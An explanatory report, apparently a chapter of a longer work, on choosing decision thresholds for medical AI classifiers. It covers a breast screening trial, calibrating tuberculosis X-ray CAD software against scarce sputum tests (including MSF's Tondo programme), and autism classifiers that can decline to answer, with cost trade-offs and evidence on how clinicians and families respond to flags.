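The detection test is also poorly suited to the aim of saving labour. Zhang reports that the health service will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, and that some images might then need only one radiologist. If the AI arm found the same number of cancers with far less reading, it would meet that condition but still fail to show the extra cancer per 1,000. The trial will measure workload and cost as secondary outcomes, but the registration does not specify how large a saving would make up for finding no more cancers.

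The first results will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers, so an AI arm could pass both main tests partly through overdiagnosis. Enrolment runs until November 2028 and the interval-cancer analysis needs about three years of follow-up, so the more informative results will come in late 2031 at the earliest.

EDITH will provide less evidence about thresholds than its size suggests, because it randomises clinic days between ways of using AI and centres between products, but does not randomise thresholds. The registration lists the AI threshold only among the factors that might affect how readers behave. Differences in results between centres will combine the effects of the threshold, the product, the X-ray equipment and the local radiologists.

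A smaller study near the end of the trial will run the competing products on stored mammograms. If the researchers publish each product's results at many thresholds, programmes could calculate how many more false positives to expect for each extra cancer detected. These results would describe only the software, so a programme that used them to choose a new threshold would still have to guess how its radiologists would respond to any extra flags.

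## Thresholds set by testing capacity: tuberculosis screening

Breast screening programmes can copy the trade-off their radiologists already make. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, and they are also short of the laboratory test that follows a suspicious X-ray. Programmes there often work out how many tests they can run and set the threshold to produce that many referrals.

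### From the X-ray to the sputum test

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Antibiotics cure it, but people who don't know they have it can pass it on. To find them, screening teams take portable X-ray machines into neighbourhoods and invite people to have an X-ray. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* describes a Nigerian team of three that screened about 90 people a day with a machine that fits in a backpack.

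Computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People whose score reaches the threshold give a sputum sample, and a laboratory runs a molecular test on it, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Anyone below the threshold normally goes home, unless they report symptoms such as a long-lasting cough. Screening for symptoms finds only some cases. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) reports 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis among 9,914 screened in rural South Africa. Of these, 78.8% had no symptoms and had a sputum test only because of their score.

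A false positive here requires little of a healthy person beyond a sputum sample and a wait for the result, but it uses up a test. WHO's toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds* (2021) assumes a price of 13 US dollars per test. According to *Expanding molecular diagnostic coverage for tuberculosis by combining computer-aided chest radiography* (2024), fewer than half of people with tuberculosis had access to molecular tests in 2022 because of their cost. Most of C_FP, the cost of a false positive, is therefore the loss of a test that somebody else could have had.

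### An approved product without a threshold

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in people aged 15 or over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of low certainty, and WHO (2025) kept it in newer guidelines. WHO based it on evaluations of three products. Its expert group looked at each product at the threshold that caught 90% of cases, and concluded that there was little difference in accuracy between the software and human readers. The 90% was a fixed point for the comparison, and WHO has not set a threshold for programmes to use. It tells them to choose one using local data, which people in this field call calibrating the threshold. (The scores still aren't probabilities afterwards.)

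EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports WHO's 2025 announcement that the six products had met its standards, following an assessment by FIND, a Geneva non-profit that works on diagnostics. A programme can buy one of these products and still not know what threshold to use.

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from the same 774 people in South Africa, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. The results show that a borrowed threshold can be badly misleading. The table shows six of the products, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

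| Product | AUC | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Sensitivity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.902 | 0.07 | 80.2% |
| Nexus | 0.897 | 0.48 | 89.1% |
| qXR | 0.878 | 0.18 | 80.6% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.865 | 0.23 | 86.0% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.03 | 64.0% |
| ChestEye | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.08 | Below 50% |

Lunit had the highest AUC, but at 0.5 it missed nearly twice as many cases as Nexus. The two companies simply number their scales differently. A threshold doesn't even transfer between studies of one product. An earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at 0.5, where the South African sensitivity was 64%. (A new software version can shift the scores again.)

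### Four ways to choose

The Stop TB Partnership, an organisation hosted by the United Nations, describes four methods for choosing a threshold in its guide and in a training module, *Introduction to Threshold Selection*.

| Method | Local data | Money and skills | Judgement left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | None | Almost none | The trade-off, which somebody else chose for another population |
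| Reactive adjustment | Scores and test results from normal operation | Some staff time | How many missed cases, or negative tests, are too many |
| Iterative calibration | Repeated samples of people, with test results | A statistician and some extra tests | Why the target has the value it has |
| Full calibration study | A test result for everyone, whatever their score | Thousands of tests, an ethics review and months of work | How much to spend to find one more case |

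**Set and forget** means taking a threshold from the supplier, the literature or an earlier project and keeping it. Stop TB Partnership does not generally recommend this, but accepts it as a compromise where there are no resources for anything else. The results can be poor. At a clinic for people with advanced HIV in Mozambique, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 missed 58 of 116 recorded cases, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. (Laboratory tests had confirmed only 24 of the 116, so the true miss rate is uncertain.)

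**Reactive adjustment** starts the same way, but the programme moves the threshold when results look wrong. If many people below the threshold turn out to have tuberculosis, the guide suggests lowering it by 0.05 to 0.1. If too few tests come back positive, the programme raises it. The laboratory reports negative tests every day, but the programme finds a missed case only if someone tests a person the software cleared. The threshold will therefore probably rise over time.

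**Iterative calibration**, designed by Google and the Stop TB Partnership, requires a programme to set a target, such as a sensitivity or a share of tests to save, before it collects data. Staff test a sample of people, adjust the threshold, add another sample and repeat until they reach the target. Having to write down a target is an improvement, but the method works equally well for a target of 80% or 95% and doesn't help the programme choose between them.

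A full calibration study that follows the WHO toolkit needs 138 people with tuberculosis to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 2%, that means testing 6,900 people, which would cost about $90,000 at $13 each. At 0.5%, it means testing 27,600 people for about $360,000. The toolkit also budgets for a study manager and about $1,000 for ethics review. Two sites that each ran 10 tests a day, 20 days a month, would take 17 months to test 6,900 people. Using stored X-rays from 138 known cases and 138 people without the disease is far cheaper, but stored cases often come from clinics, where patients are sicker than the people found through screening.

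At the end of such a study, the toolkit's online calculator shows the cases found, cases missed and cost per case at every threshold, but the user has to choose which one to use.

Programmes that buy through the Stop TB Partnership's procurement service can get a small calibration study with their purchase. Delft, the Dutch company behind CAD4TB, analyses up to 200 local X-rays, half of them from people with tuberculosis, and recommends a threshold. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. According to the Stop TB Partnership, only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a programme that has chosen its own threshold must still ask the manufacturer to set it.

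### Tests saved and cases missed

Chen and colleagues give an example from a large case-finding project in the Philippines that used qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 saves another 17% of tests and misses another 5.6% of cases. Dividing one percentage by the other doesn't give the number of tests saved per missed case, because the first is a share of all tests and the second is a share of cases, which are much rarer. Suppose 1,000 people would otherwise all have a test and 100 of them have tuberculosis (both numbers are invented). At 0.5, the programme runs 751 tests and finds about 96 cases. At 0.68, it runs 581 tests and finds 90. The higher threshold therefore saves 170 tests and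 misses 5.6 more cases, or about 30 tests saved per missed case. If only 20 of the 1,000 had tuberculosis, the same percentages would mean about 150 tests saved per missed case, and a manager could reasonably reach the opposite decision.

As the threshold rises, each increase also saves fewer tests per additional case missed. In the version with 100 cases, going from testing everyone to a threshold of 0.5 saves 57 tests per case missed, while raising the threshold further to 0.68 saves only 30 per additional case missed.

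### Tondo, Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that changed its threshold twice. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) screened people aged 15 or over from a truck in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, using CAD4TB, which gives scores from 0 to 100.

Before the software arrived, radiologists on site had sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 of the earlier X-rays and found that it would refer the same share at a threshold of 27. They aimed to match the radiologists partly so that staff would accept the software. They started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

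The truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 tests from it, so the laboratory could handle a referral rate of about 35%. In the first two weeks, the software flagged 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. With a threshold of 28, it would have flagged 29 of the 88, or 33%, so the team adopted that threshold.

After nearly eight months, the team found that only 1.5% of people scoring 28 to 31, just above the threshold, had tested positive, and raised the threshold to 32. The table shows how several thresholds would have affected the people tested by then, with each row compared to the one above it.

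| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Extra false positives per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 9 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 29 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 56 |

The team considered a threshold of 60 unacceptable because it would have missed 88 of the 340 cases. Its decisions imply an exchange rate between 29 and 56 false positives per case, although nobody stated one. The upper figure is very uncertain because it is based on seven cases, and anything from about 30 to 140 would fit the data.

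At $13 per test, the 402 tests between thresholds 28 and 32 cost about $5,200, or $750 for each of the seven cases. The average at threshold 28 is only $85 per case, so a manager who saw only the average would have had no reason to change the threshold.

Carnimeo and colleagues also interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. Staff at first resisted any loss of sensitivity, but accepted it after seeing how few people just above the threshold tested positive. They described a "sweet spot" that would catch most cases without overloading the laboratory. Slow results would lose patients, since many people in Tondo work at the port and soon move on. One worker rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100, because it sometimes cleared X-rays with something clearly visible on them. Another wanted to test people below the threshold, but added that this "uses resources,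 so maybe not".

Staff found it acceptable to miss some people because they expected anyone with tuberculosis to keep having symptoms and be found later. This reasoning fits poorly with their worry that port workers would leave before their test results arrived. A worker who leaves that soon may also be gone before his cough gets worse, and he could infect others in the meantime. The interviews ended in April 2023, before the rise to 32 in July, so they provide little evidence of how staff felt about that change. The researchers did not interview the people being screened.

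### The cases nobody counts

A programme that tests only people above its threshold finds nearly all its cases there. If it calculates sensitivity from known cases, verification bias will make the result look excellent wherever the threshold is.

In Tondo, the reported sensitivity was 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. A higher threshold cannot find more of the same cases, so these figures must count different people or have been swapped. About 5,400 people scored below the threshold while it was 28, and most of them would have been tested only if they reported symptoms. If 1% of them had tuberculosis, the software missed 54 cases and its sensitivity was 88%. If 0.2% did, it missed 11 and its sensitivity was 97%. The programme's data are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth, and the difference of 43 cases is far larger than the seven the team debated.

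Missing tests affect most of the evidence in this field. Chen and colleagues call the qXR figures from the Philippines "pseudo-estimates" because most people the software cleared had no test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* estimates accuracy in Uganda under several assumptions about the 83.1% of people who scored below the threshold for a sputum test. In the South African survey behind the 12-product comparison, about 26,000 of 35,191 people had no symptoms and a clear X-ray, so were not asked for sputum. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their sensitivity estimates too high.

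In a survey in Lesotho that Chen and colleagues cite, the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on the assumptions made about untested people. A negative test does not rule out tuberculosis either. Among people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, one routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases, so some of the software's apparent false positives are real cases.

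Verification bias distorts a comparison between two thresholds less if the programme tested nearly everyone who scored above the lower one. The estimate that raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would miss seven cases is therefore reasonable, although the numbers are small. But the programme has no such data for lowering the threshold from 28 to 24. Routine results can show that a threshold is too low but almost never that it is too high, and in Tondo the threshold was only ever raised.

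Testing a random sample of people below the threshold would show roughly how many cases it misses. If MSF had tested 1,500 of the 5,400 and found no tuberculosis, it could have been fairly confident that the rate was under 0.2%, which would mean at most about 11 missed cases among the 5,400. Those tests would have cost $19,500, nearly four times what MSF spent on the 402 tests it decided were poor value.

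### A limit or a choice

A team with 30 tests a day and 87 people in the queue can only work down from the highest score until the tests run out. Chen and colleagues describe a threshold as a "resource-allocation policy", which can suggest a more deliberate choice than this team is able to make.

This describes the move to 28 in Tondo fairly well, but not the move to 32, because the referral rate was already 32.6%, below the 35% limit. The limit also wasn't fixed, since the project had bought an extra testing machine and hired a technician, and later did so again. The team raised the threshold because it thought testing people who scored just above 28 was a poor use of money.

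That was probably right, provided the saved tests went to other people. At a threshold of 32, about one test in six was positive, so using 402 tests on newly screened people would find about 70 cases, ten times as many as the programme missed by making the change. Something like this seems to have happened. After the change, the truck screened roughly 1,400 people a month instead of 1,000 and found about 60 cases instead of about 50, while still using about 340 tests a month. If MSF had left the saved tests unused, the programme would have missed seven people to save $5,200.

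The exchange is still uncomfortable, because the seven people had already come in and had an X-ray, and the programme would have sent them home to make room for other people. A doctor seeing one of them would probably order the test. A screening programme has more reason to count both groups equally, but it should tell people that a normal result partly depends on how many tests it can provide.

When capacity really is fixed, the budget sets the trade-off, as with any cap on referrals. Using South African data, Qin and colleagues modelled a population of 9,000 people, 180 of them with tuberculosis, and 900 tests, enough for 10% of the population. Within that limit, the best product would find about 135 cases. Setting it to 90% sensitivity would find 162, but would take about 3,000 tests. The extra 2,100 tests would cost about $27,000, or roughly $1,000 per additional case. A health ministry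 or donor that pays for 900 tests has turned down those 27 cases at that price, quite possibly without having seen the figures. Funders' priorities also differ between programmes. Stop TB Partnership says that large case-finding programmes are usually limited by the number of tests in their budget, while immigration screening requires very high sensitivity.

The number of tests needed to find each case can also change. In 2026, WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announced recommendations for simpler molecular tests, for swabs that are easier to collect than sputum, and for pooling, in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and retests them individually only if the mixture is positive. With pools of four, the 402 people in Tondo who scored between the thresholds of 28 and 32 would have needed about 130 tests, or 18 per case instead of 57, assuming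 that mixing the samples hid no infections. A programme that adopts pooling should therefore reconsider a threshold it set when each person needed a separate test. Its routine data won't show the need for this, because the programme has hardly tested anyone below that threshold.

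## Screening young children for autism with a classifier that can decline to answer

Autism, a developmental condition that affects communication and behaviour, has no laboratory test, whereas a sputum sample can usually confirm or rule out tuberculosis. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing the child and questioning the parents, and a hard case may need specialists with a year-long waiting list. This is a reason to let an autism classifier decline to answer and leave the child to the clinicians, instead of always flagging the child or taking no action. A programme that allows this has to decide how bad declining to answer is compared with flagging a child who is not autistic or missing one who is.

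### What makes autism different

*Beyond Pass-Fail* (Roberts, Stern and colleagues, 2019) describes a careful diagnostic process in Illinois. A paediatrician, a speech-language pathologist, a developmental therapist and an audiologist assessed each child over two visits and then agreed on a diagnosis. Their consensus was the label, because there was nothing firmer to check it against. Many families get less consistent judgements. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* (Yogarajah, Metwally and colleagues, 2026) quotes a father in Cairo who waited more than six months for an assessment and then doubted it because different doctors had given him different answers. When a classifier disagrees with a label based on clinical judgement, the label may be wrong.

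Toddlers also cannot decide for themselves, so their parents choose for them and may act on a result before anyone has confirmed it. *Attention to Eyes Is Present but in Decline*, a commentary on an early test for infants, warns that parents may pay for unnecessary treatment after a false positive and miss chances to get help after a false negative.

A later check can find an autistic child whom earlier screening missed. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026), in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway*, describe an Australian programme in which observation between 12 and 24 months found 61.5% of autistic children, and adding a check at 42 months raised this to 96.1%. The cost of a missed case, C_FN, therefore depends largely on how much harm the delay does, which researchers disagree about. In one randomised trial, children who started a programme at 18 months gained more in language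 and daily living skills than those who started at 27 months. A later meta-analysis of very early interventions found no consistently large benefits.

A flagged child may also wait a long time for a diagnosis. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite an average of 26.9 months between a child's first developmental screening and an autism diagnosis in a large US network. Many American insurers pay for autism therapy only after a diagnosis, so a family may spend that time worried and without treatment.

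Official bodies have reached different conclusions about whether to screen. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening every child at 18 and 24 months. The US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient for children no one has raised concerns about. *Screening for autism spectrum disorders*, a review for the UK National Screening Committee, concluded that autism screening did not meet the criteria for the test itself, which include an agreed cut-off.

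### Questionnaires and medical records

The most widely used screener for toddlers is the M-CHAT-R/F, short for Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised with Follow-Up. A parent answers 20 yes-or-no questions about how the child usually behaves. *Confidence of Pediatric Primary Care Clinicians in Autism Screener Score* (Perez Liz, Wieckowski and colleagues, 2026) explains how clinicians should act on the score. A score of 0 to 2 needs no further action, and a score of 8 or more leads straight to a referral. For a score of 3 to 7, a clinician should go back over the answers with the parent before deciding. The questionnaire therefore already has two thresholds and an unresolved group between them.

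*Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* shows why the middle group needs further assessment. Of 11,190 toddlers, 459 screened positive on the questionnaire, and 33 of these were autistic. Among the 46 with high scores, 20 were autistic (43%), compared with 13 of the other 413 (3%). The follow-up interview reduced the number of positive screens from 459 to 105 and kept all 33 autistic toddlers.

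In ordinary practice, the interview often doesn't happen. The Transmitter's *Review of medical records reveals pitfalls of autism screen* reports that nearly 90% of 1,457 flagged children needed the interview, but only 43% of those got it. The results are correspondingly poor. In two large American cohorts that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, versions of the questionnaire flagged only 39% and 33% of the children who later received an autism diagnosis, with five or six false positives for each child correctly flagged.

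Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina are developing a tool that estimates a child's likelihood of autism from information already in the medical record, such as diagnostic codes, vital signs and procedures. *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences* (Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models reach an AUC of 0.76 using data from the first 30 days of life, and 0.80 by 18 months when they also use doctors' notes. Emovon and colleagues consider 0.76 comparable to the questionnaire's AUC.

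The tool needs no input from parents, which spares them a form, but a family could learn that it has flagged their child without anyone having asked them what they had noticed. Emovon and colleagues also warn that the records reflect biases in clinical practice. If doctors have tended to overlook autism in some children, a model trained on those records may overlook it too.

### When to give no answer

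Abstention means that a classifier returns no result for a child. Let C_A be its cost, which is how much worse off a child is without an answer than with the right answer straight away. It includes extra appointments, waiting and worry. As before, the expected cost is p × C_FN for taking no action and (1 − p) × C_FP for flagging, so abstaining is the best of the three when

$$\frac{C_A}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_A}{C_{FP}}$$

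Suppose a missed case has a loss of 10, a false positive 4 and no answer 1. The classifier should then take no action when the probability of autism is below 0.10, abstain between 0.10 and 0.75, and flag the child above 0.75. If it had to answer every time, the best single threshold would be 4/14, or 0.29. For a child at that threshold, either answer has an expected loss of about 2.9, so it is better to abstain, at a loss of 1, and leave the decision to a clinician.

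The range is sensitive to C_A. This table keeps the other two costs at 10 and 4.

| Cost of no answer | Abstain between |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 and 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.50 |
| 2.9 or more | Never |

The M-CHAT-R/F interview is short, so C_A, the penalty for abstaining, is low, and it makes sense to interview even a group in which 3% of children are autistic. If a case can be resolved only after a year on a waiting list, C_A is much higher and the classifier should abstain less often, even though it will then make more mistakes.

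The formula treats having no answer as equally harmful for every child, but waiting probably does more harm to an autistic child who could be getting help. If we set that harm at 3 for an autistic child and 1 for any other child, the range for declining to answer becomes 0.125 to 0.50. Most of the change is at the top of the range, where the classifier should now flag children it would otherwise have left unresolved.

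Developers usually set the two thresholds by performance instead. Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, tested this on videos of 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic. People rated the children's behaviour in the videos, and a classifier turned the ratings into a score. With a single threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was 66.5% and specificity 71.3%. Ko and colleagues then searched for the pair of thresholds with the highest Youden index, while limiting the share of children the classifier could decline to classify. With a limit of 30%, the best thresholds were 0.30 and 0.75, and sensitivity rose to 74.5% and specificity to 78.8%.

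These gains arise partly because the new percentages leave out the children who received no answer, who tend to be the hardest to classify. The researchers also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same children they used to measure performance. The thresholds also imply a judgement about how bad each error is. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, thresholds of 0.30 and 0.75 would be right for someone who thinks a missed case is 3.4 times as bad as no answer and a false positive is 4 times as bad. Few parents would consider a false positive worse than a missed case. This ranking comes from applying the Youden index to a sample in which more than half the children are autistic.

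Roberts and colleagues suggest two thresholds for a play-based test that clinicians give to toddlers with developmental problems. Children who score below the lower threshold would not need a specialist, those above the upper one could get a diagnosis in primary care, and only those in between would join the specialists' queue. Roberts and colleagues want nearly all children in the low group to be non-autistic and nearly all in the high group to be autistic. Programmes can generally get closer to both aims by moving the thresholds further apart, so these aims alone don't limit how many children fall between them.

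### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx, from the American company Cognoa, is an autism classifier that can abstain. It is a diagnostic aid, not a population screener. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development already worries a parent or health professional, and a clinician must prescribe it. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and the clinician answers a separate questionnaire. The software combines these three inputs and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

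Two studies compared the classifier's results with clinicians' diagnoses. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) covered 80 children assessed by seven specially trained primary care doctors in Missouri. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) covered 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC.

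| Result | Autistic (2025) | Not autistic (2025) | Autistic (2026) | Not autistic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 8 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Negative | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All children | 48 | 32 | 19 | 9 |

The device gave an answer for 42 of the 80 children in the 2025 study, and every answer matched the doctor's diagnosis. Sohl and colleagues therefore report 100% for sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The positive predictive value is based on 40 children, but the negative predictive value is based on only two, and two correct answers out of two are statistically compatible with a true value of about a third.

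In the 2026 study, the device gave a result for 22 of 28 children. Specialists confirmed 16 of its 17 positive results and 4 of its 5 negative ones. Specificity was 80%, with a wide confidence interval (38% to 96%) because only five of the children with a result were not autistic.

In both studies, the clinicians knew the device's result before they settled on a diagnosis, so some of the agreement may be due to the result's influence on them. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that clinicians would also see the result in normal use.

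These studies don't show how the device would perform as a screener, because about two-thirds of the children in them were autistic, compared with about one in 31 American eight-year-olds. At a prevalence of one in 31, the sensitivity and specificity from the 2026 study would give a positive predictive value of about 14%, roughly the same as the questionnaire's.

### Who pays for the unanswered cases

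In the 2025 study, most of the children who did not get an answer from the device were not autistic. The device ruled out autism for 2 of the 32 non-autistic children and gave no answer for the other 30. It also gave no answer for 8 of the 48 autistic children.

Indeterminate results did these families little harm, because their doctors still gave all 80 children a diagnosis or ruled autism out. Autistic children waited 39 days on average for a diagnosis, while the median wait for just a first appointment at Missouri's specialist centres was about 180 days for children under five and 264 for older ones. The shorter wait was probably due mostly to the doctors, who had trained in autism assessment before the study, rather than to the device. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without Canvas Dx. The device did cut the time doctors spent on structured assessment from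 about 20 minutes to 6. If a doctor without that training gets an indeterminate result, the child will probably have to wait for a specialist, which took more than a year at the Washington clinic.

With the invented costs of 10, 4 and 1, the 2025 results cost 38 for 80 children, or 0.48 per child, all of it from unanswered cases. The 2026 results cost 20 for 28 children, or 0.71 per child, because the two wrong answers cost 14 and the six unanswered cases cost 6. Leaving every child to the clinicians would have cost 1 per child. On these costs, the device was worth using in both studies, but it did worse in the one where it answered more often. (Only two errors make the difference, and another 28 children might easily have had none.)

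When accuracy figures leave out indeterminate results, a developer can improve them by making the classifier abstain more often, which leaves more families and clinicians without an answer. But customers want fewer abstentions, since a clinic gets little from a device that often gives no answer. Four of the seven doctors in the 2025 study said they were unlikely to rely on the device routinely in place of further direct observation when the result was indeterminate. Sohl and colleagues write that Canvas Dx has since switched to thresholds that leave fewer cases unanswered. This may partly explain why 21% of cases went unanswered in the 2026 study, compared with 48% in the 2025 study, though the children also differed. Neither study specifies how many extra wrong answers would be acceptable in exchange for fewer unanswered cases.

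Newer reports from the device also divide indeterminate results into low, moderate and high. In the data Cognoa used to set these categories, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children, respectively, were autistic. With the invented penalties, a 5% chance is below the lower limit of 10%, so a clinician could reasonably treat a "low" result as negative and keep the child under observation. But a parent who thinks a missed case is 30 times as bad as no answer would want the full assessment.

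### What clinicians and parents want from a tool

Before building their tool, Emovon and colleagues observed 17 routine check-ups of children aged 18 to 24 months at three Duke clinics. They then interviewed eight clinicians for about 20 minutes each and 20 caregivers for about 10 minutes each.

Clinicians wanted to know which parts of the record had produced a prediction and what to do next. They asked for a summary score with colour-coded levels of likelihood, each linked to an action, and for scripts to help them explain the system to parents. They wanted to see the information before the visit. They accepted alerts that interrupted them only if there was something useful to do, and wanted to be able to postpone them.

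Caregivers also wanted to know which data the prediction used and how AI had been used. They wanted to hear the result from the clinician during the visit, when they could ask questions, and to take home a plain summary with information about milestones and local services.

Emovon and colleagues suggest interrupting clinicians only for high-confidence predictions and leaving less certain ones in the chart for them to read beforehand. This is another two-threshold design, and it needs the same judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. The study doesn't report how many false alarms clinicians or caregivers would accept to find one more autistic child, though researchers have asked people similar questions about cancer screening. The closest evidence it reports is clinicians' complaint that existing questionnaires overestimate risk and worry parents unnecessarily. Clinicians also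 complained of delays after referral because too few people can do the evaluations. It isn't obvious which alerts would be actionable in a clinic with a year's wait.

Yogarajah and colleagues held focus groups in six Egyptian governorates with 21 parents of autistic children and 28 health professionals. Nineteen of the professionals but only 9 of the parents expressed support for AI screening. Seventeen parents and 23 professionals brought up privacy, and 15 parents and 17 professionals wanted results they could understand. (These are counts of people who raised a subject, not votes.) One mother said an early warning would let her see a doctor sooner instead of waiting for years. A father wanted a person to talk to and "not an app that gives me a score".

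Many of these families had little access to specialists, and one mother lived two hours from the nearest centre. A flag would mean a series of journeys that she said she could not afford. The sample included only parents of autistic children, so the study cannot show how parents feel after a false alarm.

### When doctors and families do not follow a flag

Doctors often do not refer children whom the questionnaire flags. *Only 39% Of Toddlers Who Fail Autism Screening Are Referred* summarises a study by Karen Pierce and colleagues of 203 paediatricians who had screened more than 59,400 infants and toddlers. The paediatricians referred 39% of the children who screened positive, and Pierce says they did not refer the others because they thought the result was wrong. When a parent was also worried, they referred 70%.

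Hess (2020) reports that in another study, *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers*, about 4% of flagged children got all three recommended referrals: to an autism specialist, for a hearing test and to early-intervention services. Parents' refusals do not explain the shortage of early-intervention referrals, because the study counted children as referred to those services even if their parents declined.

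Families do not always act on a result above the cut-off either. In a randomised trial at 31 American practices, half were trained to use the M-CHAT-R/F as designed, while the others carried on as usual. Each group had about 3,000 children. Vivanti (2024), in *The Impact of Using Standardized Autism Screening on Referral to Specialist Evaluation*, reports that the trained practices referred 186 children, at an average age of 20.7 months, and the others referred 39, at 23.6 months. Psychology Today's *What Happens When an Autism Screening Flags More Mild Cases* adds that although the evaluation was free, only 53% of the families referred by the trained practices attended (about 99 children), compared with 92% of those referred by the others (about 36).

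The trial's researchers suggest that doctors relying on their own judgement may have conveyed more urgency than doctors passing on a questionnaire result. They also mention that the children diagnosed after referral by the trained practices had milder difficulties. The trial also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Psychology Today.

A larger analysis supports the idea that the child's difficulties influence whether they attend an evaluation. Wieckowski, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Autism Screening*, studied 895 flagged children from two screening studies. Those who attended an evaluation had higher scores than those who did not. Attendance was 38% when the first positive screen was at 12 months, 30% at 15 months and 57% at 18 months. It did not differ significantly by sex, race, ethnicity or the mother's education within either study.

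### Mistakes or evidence about the threshold

Someone who ignores a flag may think the child is less likely to be autistic than the score suggests, or may agree about the probability but weigh the consequences differently. Only the first reason can be a factual mistake, while the second is information about where the threshold should be. Some families may also want the evaluation but be unable to get to it.

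The evidence on doctors points mostly to mistakes. Perez Liz and colleagues asked four clinicians for their opinions on 50 toddlers with developmental concerns. The clinicians were unsure and abstained on 25, and their firm opinions matched the questionnaire for 21 of the other 25. In a related study by the same team, clinicians were right every time they said "definitely autism", but only 57% of the time when they said "definitely not". Doctors who dismiss a flag because the child seems fine are relying on the second, less accurate kind of judgement.

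The trial supports the same conclusion. Drexel University's *Standardized Autism Screening During Pediatric Well Visits Identified More, Younger Children* reports that most of the children who attended an evaluation were autistic, in both arms. That means at least 50 of the 99 children evaluated in the practices that used the questionnaire strictly were autistic, while the practices that carried on as usual could have found at most 36. Strict use therefore found more autistic children, even though nearly half the families did not attend an evaluation. The researchers conclude that clinicians should not override the screener.

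That conclusion is too strong for practices with results like those of the two American cohorts, where only about one flagged child in six was autistic. A doctor who refers every flagged child in such a practice accepts five or six false positives per case, and someone who thinks that is too many has reason to want a higher threshold. The number of false positives also depends on which diagnoses the flag is meant to predict. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a study in which 18% of flagged children later received an autism diagnosis and another 59% a different neurodevelopmental diagnosis. If the aim is to find children who need help of some kind, most of those flags were right, and a doctor who ignored them because the child did not seem autistic was pursuing a narrower goal.

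Families' decisions about whether to attend an evaluation seem more informative. Parents see the child every day, and those whose children score higher are more likely to attend, as if they were applying a higher threshold of their own. For some, the burden of an evaluation may outweigh the benefit of an earlier answer about mild difficulties. Practical obstacles also matter. In a trial that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, 11% of families with someone to guide them through the system completed an autism evaluation, compared with 4% of those without. That gap suggests that some families who miss an evaluation would accept one if it were easier to reach.

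A programme should allow for non-attendance at follow-up when it sets its threshold. Suppose a lower threshold flags 100 more children, 10 of them autistic. If every family attended, there would be 9 extra false positives per extra case found. If only 40% attend, and autistic children are no more likely to come than the others, the programme finds 4 of the 10 but still needlessly worries 90 families, more than 22 for each case found. Families of children just above the threshold are also the least likely to attend.

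A programme could learn why families decline evaluation by offering home evaluations to a random sample of them. If autism were less common among their children than among children with the same scores who attended, the parents would have had information that the screener lacked. If the rates were the same, the programme would need to ask whether those families had been unable to attend or had not wanted to.

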